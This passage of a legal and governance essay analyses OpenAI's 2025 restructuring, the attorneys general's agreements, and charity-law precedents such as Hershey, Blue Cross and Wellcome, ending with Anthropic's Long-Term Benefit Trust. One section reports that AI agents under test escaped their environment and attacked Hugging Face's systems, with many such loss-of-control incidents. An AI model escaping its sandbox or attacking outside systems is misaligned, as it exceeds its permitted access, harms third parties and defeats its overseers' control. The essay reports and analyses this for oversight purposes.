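This promise undercuts the argument from impracticability. People usually need cy-près because the donor never thought about failure, but OpenAI's leaders had thought about it and planned to use the organisation's staff and computers to help whichever project was ahead. The promise also supports reading the mission as an outcome, because an organisation that existed to build AGI itself would have no reason to help someone else do it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025),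 from a campaign whose authors include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, goes further and argues that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete.

But the promise applies only if the leading project is safe and shares OpenAI's values. OpenAI's letter describes a different danger, that companies with no charitable mission will win, which the Charter doesn't cover. A lab that thinks its rivals are reckless can keep racing without breaking such a promise. The people who decide whether a rival is safe enough also work for the lab that would have to stop, so they are unlikely to judge the rival generously.

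The promise also has limited legal force, because it appears in the Charter and not in the certificate of either the nonprofit or the company. Not For Private Gain notes that it would have to be in the company's certificate to bind the company legally. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general require the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, which gives the two officials a published commitment to cite. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". OpenAI has still not explained publicly how it would decide when to stop, or what assistance it would give.

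### The agreements of October 2025

Nobody had to prove that OpenAI's purpose had failed, because OpenAI agreed to keep it. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains no finding about impracticability and no mention of cy-près. Bonta agreed not to object, on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights. On 28 October Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, more than a year after she had begun her review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

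Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two agreements. It still considered the restructuring contrary to the mission, but substantially better than the first plan. Comparing the three arrangements shows most of the difference.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in decisions on safety and security |
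| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and must approve decisions on safety and security |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as a published principle |
| Nonprofit governs AGI itself | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Nonprofit's grants | Few | Health care, education and science | Health and curing diseases, and protecting society from AI's risks |

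The most unusual concession is that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. On other matters they have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others, as in any public benefit corporation. In effect, the old rule that the mission comes first still applies to safety and security decisions. The agreements do not closely define which decisions these are, and OpenAI has not published its own definition. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, might greatly affect public safety and still not count as one.

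The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can delay or stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

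Other terms protect the wording of the mission. The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing, so he has time to go to court, but he cannot veto the change himself.

The nonprofit's own mission has less explicit protection. Under the memorandum, the purpose in its certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". This fixes the mission on the day of the deal, but no term expressly forbids the board to amend it later or requires notice if it does. The board must carry out the purpose in the certificate, but an amendment would change that purpose. If the board tried to amend it, the question of which assets stayed bound to the old purpose would arise again, and the memorandum would not settle it.

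The choice of grants raises the scholars' objection again in a milder form. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, announced that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on resilience against AI's risks. Because it no longer offers these grants as a replacement for control, they don't have to pass the test for a substitute, but they do have to fit the existing purpose. Using AI to find new drugs spreads the technology's benefits and so fits that purpose well, whereas conventional medical charity does not. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had accepted that the Foundation's chosen areas were in line with the mission, though it thought the spending was slow.

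### The first year under the agreements

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared each of the 20 commitments with what was publicly known and found that OpenAI had kept five and presumably kept eight more. It marked three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. These are campaigners' judgments, and "presumably" often means only that no evidence of a breach had become public.

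#### The mission

One of the five was the promise to leave the mission unchanged. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement on its tax forms six times in nine filings, and had removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. The purpose in the certificate did not change, so *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that graded the company after one year, goes too far in treating this as removing safety from the mission itself. But a charity's tax filings can be evidence of its purpose, as they were in *Queen of Angels*, and a future board that wanted to spend less on safety could cite the shorter statement.

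#### The second director

OpenAI had a year to ensure that one nonprofit director besides Kolter did not also sit on the company's board. This matters because a director on both boards owes a duty to the charity when acting for the nonprofit, and to shareholders, among others, when acting for the company. Two directors who joined in July 2026 took seats on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

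On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement about six weeks early. A strict reader could quibble, since the memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Delaware's version, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported it, requires only two members who do not serve on both boards, and the nonprofit now has them.

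Nine of OpenAI's 11 directors still sit on both its nonprofit and company boards, so they can outvote the other two on any question, including who should run the company. Christiano's appointment probably matters more on the safety committee, where expertise carries some weight and members owe a duty only to the mission. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If the board had only wanted someone friendly to fill the second seat, it could have chosen a less critical candidate.

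#### The mission report

The company must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in early September 2026, though OpenAI had until late October to publish one. The first report may have been published since. These reports are outsiders' best chance of seeing how the nonprofit uses its powers, because Delaware does not normally require public benefit corporations to report to the public. But the agreement lets OpenAI decide what the reports contain, and it could satisfy the wording by describing how many people use its products. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover harder matters, such as when the safety committee had intervened and how directors handled conflicts between their two roles.

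#### The safety committee

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Inquirer in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In May 2026, Kolter gave some such evidence at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. This partly answers Weissman's point, though Kolter did not disclose which models were involved or what worried the committee.

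The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 there was no public sign that it had its own staff. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The researchers do work at the company, but his description of the nonprofit's role is worrying because under the agreements the nonprofit is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

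### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the first large test of the committee's oversight. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity in June and advised that the tests did not need to stop. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. Either it was told and failed to act on the warning, or it was not told, in which case its right to approve safety decisions gives it much less control than it appears to. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

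On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without enough supervision. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits it made from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for every violation. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that he was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened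 its safeguards.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance law, not charity law, but some of its allegations would suit a charity case. Bonta accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". Proof that the directors had put growth first in a safety decision would also be strong evidence that they had broken the rule that only the mission counts in such decisions. He also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigators, although the memorandum requires it to keep his office informed about its operations in regular meetings.

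Bonta may have had practical reasons to choose other laws. Unfair-competition law carries fixed penalties, and a nuisance claim lets a judge order changes without deciding what the mission requires or what "safety and security" covers. A charity claim would have forced the court to decide both. A win for California might also do little to clarify the Foundation's duties, because Bonta could bring the same claims against an AI company that had never had a charitable purpose.

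## Redirecting a controlling stake in a company

The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI. A controlling stake in a company gives its holder a share of the company's money and the power to choose its directors. A court or board can redirect either one without the other.

The Milton Hershey School Trust, a Pennsylvania charity that controls the Hershey chocolate company, shows how much a charity's share of a company's votes can differ from its share of the stock. According to Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the trust owned about 32% of the company's shares in 2002 but had about 77% of the votes, because the company had two classes of stock. An order to spend the trust's dividends on a hospital would not have affected who ran the company, but an order to give up the voting shares would have, even if the trust had kept spending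 all its money on the same school.

The legal rule also depends on what the stake is for. Brody explains that a restriction on a charity's investments is normally administrative, so changing it requires deviation rather than cy-près. The exception is an investment that advances the charity's purpose in some way besides producing money. A school for poor children, for example, can teach them without owning a chocolate company. But the OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI is supposed to help ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so a court might treat giving up that power as a change of purpose.

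### Spending the Hershey trust's surplus

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphan boys in 1909. In 1918 he gave its trust almost everything he owned, including shares in his company then worth $60 million. The deed allowed the trustees to spend the money only on the school. The company then grew much faster than the school, and by the early 1960s the trust had built up a large surplus.

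Samuel Hinkle, the chocolate company's president, proposed using $50 million of the Hershey trust's money for a medical school and teaching hospital. Hershey Community Archives' *$50 Million Phone Call* quotes his reasoning that Milton Hershey "was so interested in relieving human suffering" that he would have approved. The trust's board and the state attorney general's office agreed, and Hinkle offered the money to Pennsylvania State University. On 23 August 1963 the Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts in Pennsylvania, approved the gift under cy-près. The hospital had to be in Derry Township, where the deed had placed the school.

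This was a very loose use of the doctrine. A medical school does not house or teach orphans, and it is a close substitute only if the original purpose was as broad as relieving suffering. Hinkle also sat on the board of the company that managed the trust and was a trustee of the university that received the money. Critics have since argued that the surplus existed only because the school had failed to admit more children. Because the attorney general supported the transfer, no public official put that argument to the court.

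The same court was stricter in 1999, when it refused to let the trust spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute. The judge found that the Hersheys' main intention was to care for as many children at the school as its income allowed.

In 2020 the trust proposed something much closer to that intention. Fernandez and Keith (2020), in *Court green lights Hershey's $350 million plan for six free childhood centers*, report that the school asked to open centres around Pennsylvania for 900 children aged up to five from low-income families. By then the charity had about $14 billion and 2,200 pupils, and said it had struggled for decades to recruit more, partly because parents did not want to send their children away. The judge, who described the problem as "too many resources and not enough places to put them to good use", agreed that keeping all the available income in Hershey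 would be impractical and wasteful. He let the school spend 25% of its endowment income on the centres.

The orders of 1963 and 2020 both redirected money and left the trust in control of the chocolate company. They are useful precedents for a charity with more money than its work requires, but neither court had to decide what should happen to the trust's voting control of the company.

### The blocked sale of 2002

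The trustees tried to give up those votes in 2002. Hershey shares then made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion, so a bad few years for one company could have hurt the school. Spreading the money across many companies would have reduced that risk without lowering the expected return. In December 2001, the attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify. On 25 July 2002, the Wall Street Journal revealed that they planned to sell the company.

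The deed gave the trustees full power over investments and did not require them to keep the shares, so they did not need cy-près to sell them. But residents and workers feared that a buyer would close factories, and organised a campaign called "Derail the Sale". The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the Orphans' Court to intervene. His main witness, a former Hershey chief executive, predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and shut older plants. The trustees answered that the trust existed for the school, not the local economy.

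On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan sided with Fisher. *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002) describes his injunction, which barred the trustees from any agreement that could commit the trust to a sale. The trustees continued to collect bids while they appealed. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. On 17 September, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

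The appeal court upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one. The majority asked only whether Morgan had any reasonable grounds for granting it, so the decision does not establish that a charity must keep a company for the sake of the company's neighbours. Pellegrini dissented in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* because the trustees had not yet decided to sell anything. He warned that the majority's reasoning would let the attorney general become fully involved in the decisions of every charity in the state.

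Pennsylvania's legislature then went further than the judges had. Under a law signed that November, trustees who want to sell a controlling interest that they received from the trust's founder must first notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary, for example to avoid harm to the charity's purpose. No such law applies to the OpenAI Foundation, but the episode shows that a state can treat a company controlled by a charity as a local asset.

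Keeping control did not protect the town for long. In 2007 Hershey announced it would cut 1,500 jobs and open a factory in Mexico, though a new owner might have cut more. The trust also became less diversified. Fortune (2016) reported that Hershey shares accounted for more than two-thirds of its investments.

### What the share price showed

Klick and Sitkoff used the failed sale to estimate what the trust's control was costing. Their method, called an event study, compares how a share moved on the day of some news with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market that day:

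abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return is based on how Hershey's shares moved with the S&P 500 over the 100 trading days before the news broke. On 25 July, when the planned sale became public, the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30, an abnormal return of 25.5%. On 18 September, the first trading day after the trustees abandoned the sale, the shares fell to $65.00, an abnormal return of −11.8%.

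From the first figure they calculated that the company would have been worth $2.7 billion more without the trust in control, and that the trust's share of this was about $850 million, or roughly $67,000 for each resident of Hershey. They concluded that the trustees had failed to use their votes to make the company more valuable, and that Fisher had made the loss permanent.

The dollar figures are probably too high, because Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% to the company's value after the jump, $10.7 billion. Applying it to the value the day before gives about $2.2 billion, and about $700 million for the trust. That is still a very large loss for a charity that had 1,700 pupils when they wrote.

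The study has other limits, most of which Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge. It covers only one company, whose shares can jump for unrelated reasons. To check for this, they measured Hershey's returns on 600 randomly chosen days, and the movements on 25 July and 18 September were still unusual. The fall on the day of the injunction was not significant by the usual standard in that test. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually on 25 July, and allowing for those rises reduces the main result to 22.6%.

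The reason investors valued the company more highly is less clear. They may have expected better management, savings from a merger, or a buyer willing to overpay. The trust would have gained in each case, but only an expectation of better management is evidence that it had supervised the company badly. The study also cannot show whether every charity makes a poor controlling owner or only this one did.

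Share price was a suitable test for the Hershey trust because the trust needed the company only for money, but the same test could mislead a court about OpenAI. If OpenAI's shares rose on news that the Foundation was giving up control, a judge could not tell from the price alone whether the Foundation had managed its investment badly or had been doing its job by delaying profitable models that were not safe enough.

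### Blue Cross of California and the price of a charity's business

The people who campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring mainly used California's health insurers as a precedent. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It initially resisted the idea that it owed the public a large payment, because it was still a nonprofit and still owned most of WellPoint. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it denied that it was converting the nonprofit into a business.

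After continued pressure from state regulators and consumer groups, Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996 on very different terms. Two new grant-making foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment, received more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares. WellPoint's shares had traded on the stock market for three years, so most of this value did not depend on an appraiser's estimate. The foundations would also gain if the shares rose further before they sold them.

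The deal kept the HealthCare Foundation from controlling WellPoint. The foundation held most of the company's shares at first, but it had to sell them over time and accept limits on how it voted them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) notes that the foundations created by these conversions were governed separately from the companies that had produced their wealth. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that this independence was one of the principles the insurance cases had established.

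The coalition asked for the same treatment in its April 2025 *Petition for Attorney General Action*. It wanted a full valuation of OpenAI's charitable assets and their transfer to one or more independent nonprofits. The restructuring agreements instead left the Foundation a stake in OpenAI and power over it, with largely the same people on both boards.

Blue Cross is a strong precedent on price and independence, but a weaker one on charitable purpose. Grants for clinics and public health can do much of what a nonprofit health insurer was meant to do, but no grant can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. The conversion was also a settlement with regulators, so it produced no judicial opinion on when a charity may exchange its business for cash.

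### How the Wellcome Trust obtained leave to diversify

Henry Wellcome, who built a large drug company, died in 1936 and left all its shares to the Wellcome Trust in London, whose trustees were to use the income mainly for medical research. For fifty years the trust depended almost entirely on that one company's profits, the same problem the Hershey trustees had tried to solve. In 1986 the Wellcome trustees listed the company on the London Stock Exchange and sold about a quarter of it.

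The trustees also needed wider investment powers, because selling more shares would have made little sense if they could put the proceeds into only a narrow range of assets. In *Steel v. Wellcome Custodian Trustees*, reported in 1988, the High Court gave them nearly the freedom of someone investing their own money, when about 90% of the fund was still in the company's shares. They did not have to prove that medical research had failed as a purpose, because they were asking only to change how they held the money that paid for it. An American court would probably call such a change deviation.

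The trust sold shares worth more than £2 billion in 1992, which reduced its stake to about 40%. In 1995 it agreed to sell the rest to Glaxo, a rival drug company. Glaxo took over the business and closed its main British research site. The trust lost any say over the company's laboratories but became one of the world's largest independent funders of medical research.

Selling in stages gave the Wellcome trustees time to see what the shares were worth and change course if the first sale went badly. The Hershey trustees tried to sell everything at once, kept the plan secret until a newspaper found out, and lost public support within days. But the Wellcome trustees could also give up control and still carry out their mission, because they could pay for medical research whoever owned the drug company.

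### What the OpenAI Foundation holds

The Foundation's power over OpenAI comes from its Class N shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) says these shares give the Foundation "almost complete control" over who sits on the company's board. The Foundation also owns ordinary shares as an investment, a stake of about 26%, and it could sell all of them and still choose OpenAI's directors. Bracy and co-author Orson Aguilar, who belong to the coalition that petitioned the attorney general, present this as a risk that investors should know about. For a charity, the arrangement is an advantage because the charity can sell shares to raise money without giving up power.

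EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to OpenAI shares another $26.8 billion. If the equity was 26% of the company, the whole company was worth about $540 billion. The $167 billion includes no price for the power to choose directors, and nobody has published one.

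The stake's current value is uncertain because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market. In July 2026 Bracy and Aguilar wrote that a listing could value OpenAI at as much as $1 trillion, which would make a 26% stake worth $260 billion. In September Sam Altman put the listing on hold, saying that safety and alignment should come first (Revell 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion between September and November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. The $260 billion figure is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate than as the current value. New investment could also have reduced the Foundation's percentage stake.

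The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or about 0.025% of the $167 billion it held at the end of the year. Most large grant-making foundations in the United States must pay out about 5% of their assets annually, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy explains that the rule does not apply because the Foundation is legally a public charity, despite its name. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation acquired its present stake only in October 2025 and cannot make grants with shares it has not sold. But it will have to sell some equity, or find cash elsewhere, if it wants to give on a scale that matches its wealth.

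### If control no longer served the mission

Suppose a judge finds in 2030 that the Foundation's control of OpenAI no longer helps to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Foundation could still pursue that purpose in other ways, so the purpose would not have failed. The judge would first need to decide whether giving up control called for deviation or cy-près.

The reason for the finding would matter just as much. The directors might have ignored years of warnings from their own safety committee, a problem that a new board could solve. They might have tried to act and found that staff and investors could always defeat them. Or OpenAI might have fallen so far behind its competitors that controlling it made little difference, which a new board would not change.

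The judge could consider four remedies, separately or together.

| Remedy | Who would choose OpenAI's directors | What would happen to the money | Likely legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| New directors for the Foundation | The Foundation | It stays in OpenAI shares | A suit to enforce the directors' duties |
| Transfer to another charity | The new charity | It moves too, or stays with the Foundation | A court order, or a settlement with the attorneys general |
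| Sale of equity | The Foundation | It becomes cash and other investments | A board decision, if the proceeds serve the same purpose |
| Sale of control | OpenAI's other shareholders | The Foundation receives a payment and may keep its equity | Probably cy-près, if control is part of the purpose |

#### Keeping the shares under new directors

This remedy keeps both the money and the power in charitable hands, and it doesn't require a buyer or a valuation. It also has good precedents. In November 2002 Fisher announced that ten of the Hershey trust's 17 board members would leave and four new ones would join. The Massachusetts court that redirected Francis Jackson's anti-slavery fund also removed the trustees who would not carry out its order. A judge could go further with the OpenAI Foundation and require that most of its directors not sit on the company's board.

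The record of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark suggests that a charity can control a successful company for a long time. The foundation controls the maker of well-known diabetes and weight-loss drugs and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. The comparison with AI companies is limited because selling more of a useful drug usually fits a foundation's interest in health, while releasing AI models faster may conflict with safety.

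The main risk is that new directors would face the same pressures as the old ones. OpenAI's staff could threaten to quit again, as they did in 2023. Politics could also affect who is appointed. In the Hershey case, all four of the new members came from central Pennsylvania, where opposition to the sale had been strongest. An attorney general who forces out a board has a lot of influence over the next one, and might prefer people who will protect local jobs or tax revenue over people who understand AI.

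#### Moving the shares to another charity

If the Foundation could not be made independent of OpenAI, a judge could give its shares to an independent charity. The Buck Trust offers some support for this. After the San Francisco Foundation lost its case, it resigned and another body took over, but the trust's purpose stayed the same. The California health foundations are a precedent for putting the money from a converted charity under separate boards.

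The judge could move only some of the assets, for example by giving the Class N shares to a small charity that owns no ordinary shares in OpenAI, with perhaps $1 billion to pay for lawyers and technical staff. Its directors would gain nothing for the charity by letting the company grow faster. The Foundation could keep the remaining equity, worth about $139 billion at the 2025 valuation, and concentrate on grants.

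Finding a suitable recipient would be difficult. Few AI safety organisations have ever supervised a large company, and many depend on donors with investments in OpenAI or its competitors. A charity that campaigns for a halt to AI development might use the shares to close the company, which some people would consider the best use of them and others a betrayal of the mission. The new holder could also exercise the Class N rights only if the company's certificate of incorporation allowed it, or if the company amended the certificate. A small charity with great power and one source of funds would be an obvious target for pressure.

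#### Selling equity to fund safety work

Selling ordinary shares is the easiest remedy to justify legally. As long as the Foundation spends the proceeds within its existing purpose, it is only exchanging one investment for another. The Wellcome Trust is the closest precedent for the sale, and the Hershey orders of 1963 and 2020 show that a charity can spend more widely without giving up its votes. Unlike the Wellcome trustees, the Foundation would keep control because of the Class N shares.

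If the Foundation sold a tenth of its equity for $14 billion and spent 5% of that each year, it could give away $700 million a year, about 17 times its grants in 2025. It would also be less exposed to a fall in OpenAI's value, which is why the coalition wants it to diversify. The next table compares keeping all the equity with selling half of it at the end-2025 valuation, assuming that the proceeds hold their value.

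| What happens to OpenAI's value after the sale | Foundation keeps all its equity | Foundation sells half first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 80% | $28 billion | $84 billion |
| Stays the same | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| Triples | $421 billion | $280 billion |

A serious argument for keeping the shares is that OpenAI's value will probably rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work may need the most money. A charity that sold early would then have less to spend when the danger was greatest. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, argues more simply that OpenAI's success will give the nonprofit more to spend. But money that arrives late may be of little use for research that takes ten years, and holding shares that rise in value gives the Foundation's directors a reason not to slow the company down. Selling some of the equity over several years would be a reasonable compromise.

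Selling the stake could be difficult. Unless OpenAI lists on a stock market, the Foundation would have to find private buyers or sell to OpenAI, whose directors it appoints. Buyers might demand a discount for shares in a company that somebody else controls. A very large sale could also push the price down, or look like a warning from the people who know the company best. If the judge's concern was that the Foundation was not using its power, the proceeds would not solve that problem.

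#### Giving up control for a price

The Foundation could instead agree to cancel the Class N shares in return for payment. This would make the most sense if OpenAI had fallen so far behind that its conduct no longer affected how AGI turned out. The best precedent is Blue Cross, where a charity gave up a business and new charities received its value. Klick and Sitkoff's results suggest that investors may pay a lot to be free of a charity's control. Wrigley's bid for Hershey was 42% above the share price before the news, though they warn that a bidder may have its own reasons for paying too much.

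Suppose investors would value OpenAI 10% more highly without the Foundation in control. If the company is worth $540 billion, that is a gain of $54 billion. The Foundation owns 26% of the ordinary shares, so its stake would rise by about $14 billion. The other $40 billion would go to the remaining shareholders unless they paid the Foundation for it. Without such a payment, a judge who looked only at the rise in the value of the Foundation's shares might think it had done well, although it had given away most of what its control was worth to investors.

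The market price of WellPoint's shares gave regulators a starting point for valuing Blue Cross, but the Class N shares have no market. The parties would have to rely on appraisers, and Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board should not choose them. The two attorneys general would probably also have to approve, since the restructuring agreements assume that the Foundation keeps its power.

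Even a fair price might not justify the sale, because it would reflect what control is worth to shareholders, while the Foundation holds control for the public. The power to delay one dangerous model could prevent a disaster, and an appraisal would not include that benefit. The Foundation could use the money to monitor OpenAI from outside, as Chan Loui and Horwitz suggested in 2025, but it could then only publish its concerns and hope someone acted on them.

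The Foundation also could not count on buying control back. If OpenAI caught up with its competitors two years later, the Foundation would have money but no vote when a vote had become useful again. This remedy therefore needs the strongest evidence of the four. A judge who was unsure whether control had failed permanently could order a new board, let the Foundation sell some equity, and revisit the question after a few years.

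## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the law of purpose trusts

The OpenAI Foundation holds both voting power and wealth, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors but has no claim on its profits. If the Trust failed, a court could decide who should use its votes but would have almost no money to redirect.

### What the Trust holds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 17 November before selling shares to the public, says that Anthropic created the Trust to help it balance that purpose responsibly against the interests of stockholders and others.

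The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which elects and removes a majority of the board. In 2023 the Class T shares still carried a very small financial claim, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The remaining share has no economic rights and no expiry date.

Before the offering, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors. But one of the Trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). During those months the Trust's directors held only three of the six filled seats, which was not a majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

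The Trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
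- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, and no financial interest in Anthropic. None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety research, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

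*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic must also notify them before certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares.

Anthropic's charitable-sounding wealth is in its own Public Benefit Fund rather than the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into the Fund. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, at which the shares were worth about $70 billion. They are called Class N shares, like the OpenAI Foundation's special shares, but Anthropic's version has no votes. Whether cy-près could apply to the Fund depends on its legal form and terms, but the Fund would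 at least give a court assets to redirect.

### Who can change or end it

Anthropic's stockholders have been able to change the Trust, or remove its powers, without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, describe this as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. It requires a supermajority, which grows over time. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, until November 2025 one route required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred shares. A second route relied on majorities of the founders' and preferred stock.

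This failsafe was not in the company's certificate of incorporation before the offering. Under the certificate, stockholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. loops inferred that the power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October.

The share offering of November 2026 changed who could assemble a large majority. Through a company they own together, Anthropic's seven founders now hold one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9%. If a vote on the Trust works like other stockholder votes, outside investors cannot win it without the founders.

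Employees have a separate Class E stock, which votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it in September as a tie-breaker on some issues. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. On that reading, a power that once protected investors from the trustees now belongs mostly to people who work at the company.

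The founders' share lapses if the number of founders still at Anthropic, out of the original seven, stays below three for 90 days. The Trust would then have much more influence, since it would still choose most of the board and no other holder would have a guaranteed majority. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's own share disappears or passes to someone who doesn't share its mission. Even then, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

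### Whether the Trust is charitable

No court has decided whether the Trust is charitable, but it probably is not. A charitable trust must serve only charitable ends, and the Trust exists to help a business balance a public benefit against its investors' profits, which are a private end. The enforcement terms also suggest that the Trust is not charitable, because they rely on the company and its stockholders rather than the attorney general.

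A lawyer could argue the opposite. The Trust receives none of the profits, its trustees have no stake in them, and the people it is meant to protect are the public at large. On this view, profit is only a limit on what the trustees can demand. But Anthropic gave its investors the power to end the Trust by vote, which a charity's founders cannot normally do.

Whether the Trust is charitable matters less in Delaware than it would elsewhere. A purpose trust there is valid even if it "might not be deemed to be for charitable purposes", so the Trust does not need to be a charity to exist. The main difference is supervision by Delaware's attorney general, who could act to protect a charitable trust for the public but has no comparable general role over a noncharitable one.

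### How Delaware permits purpose trusts

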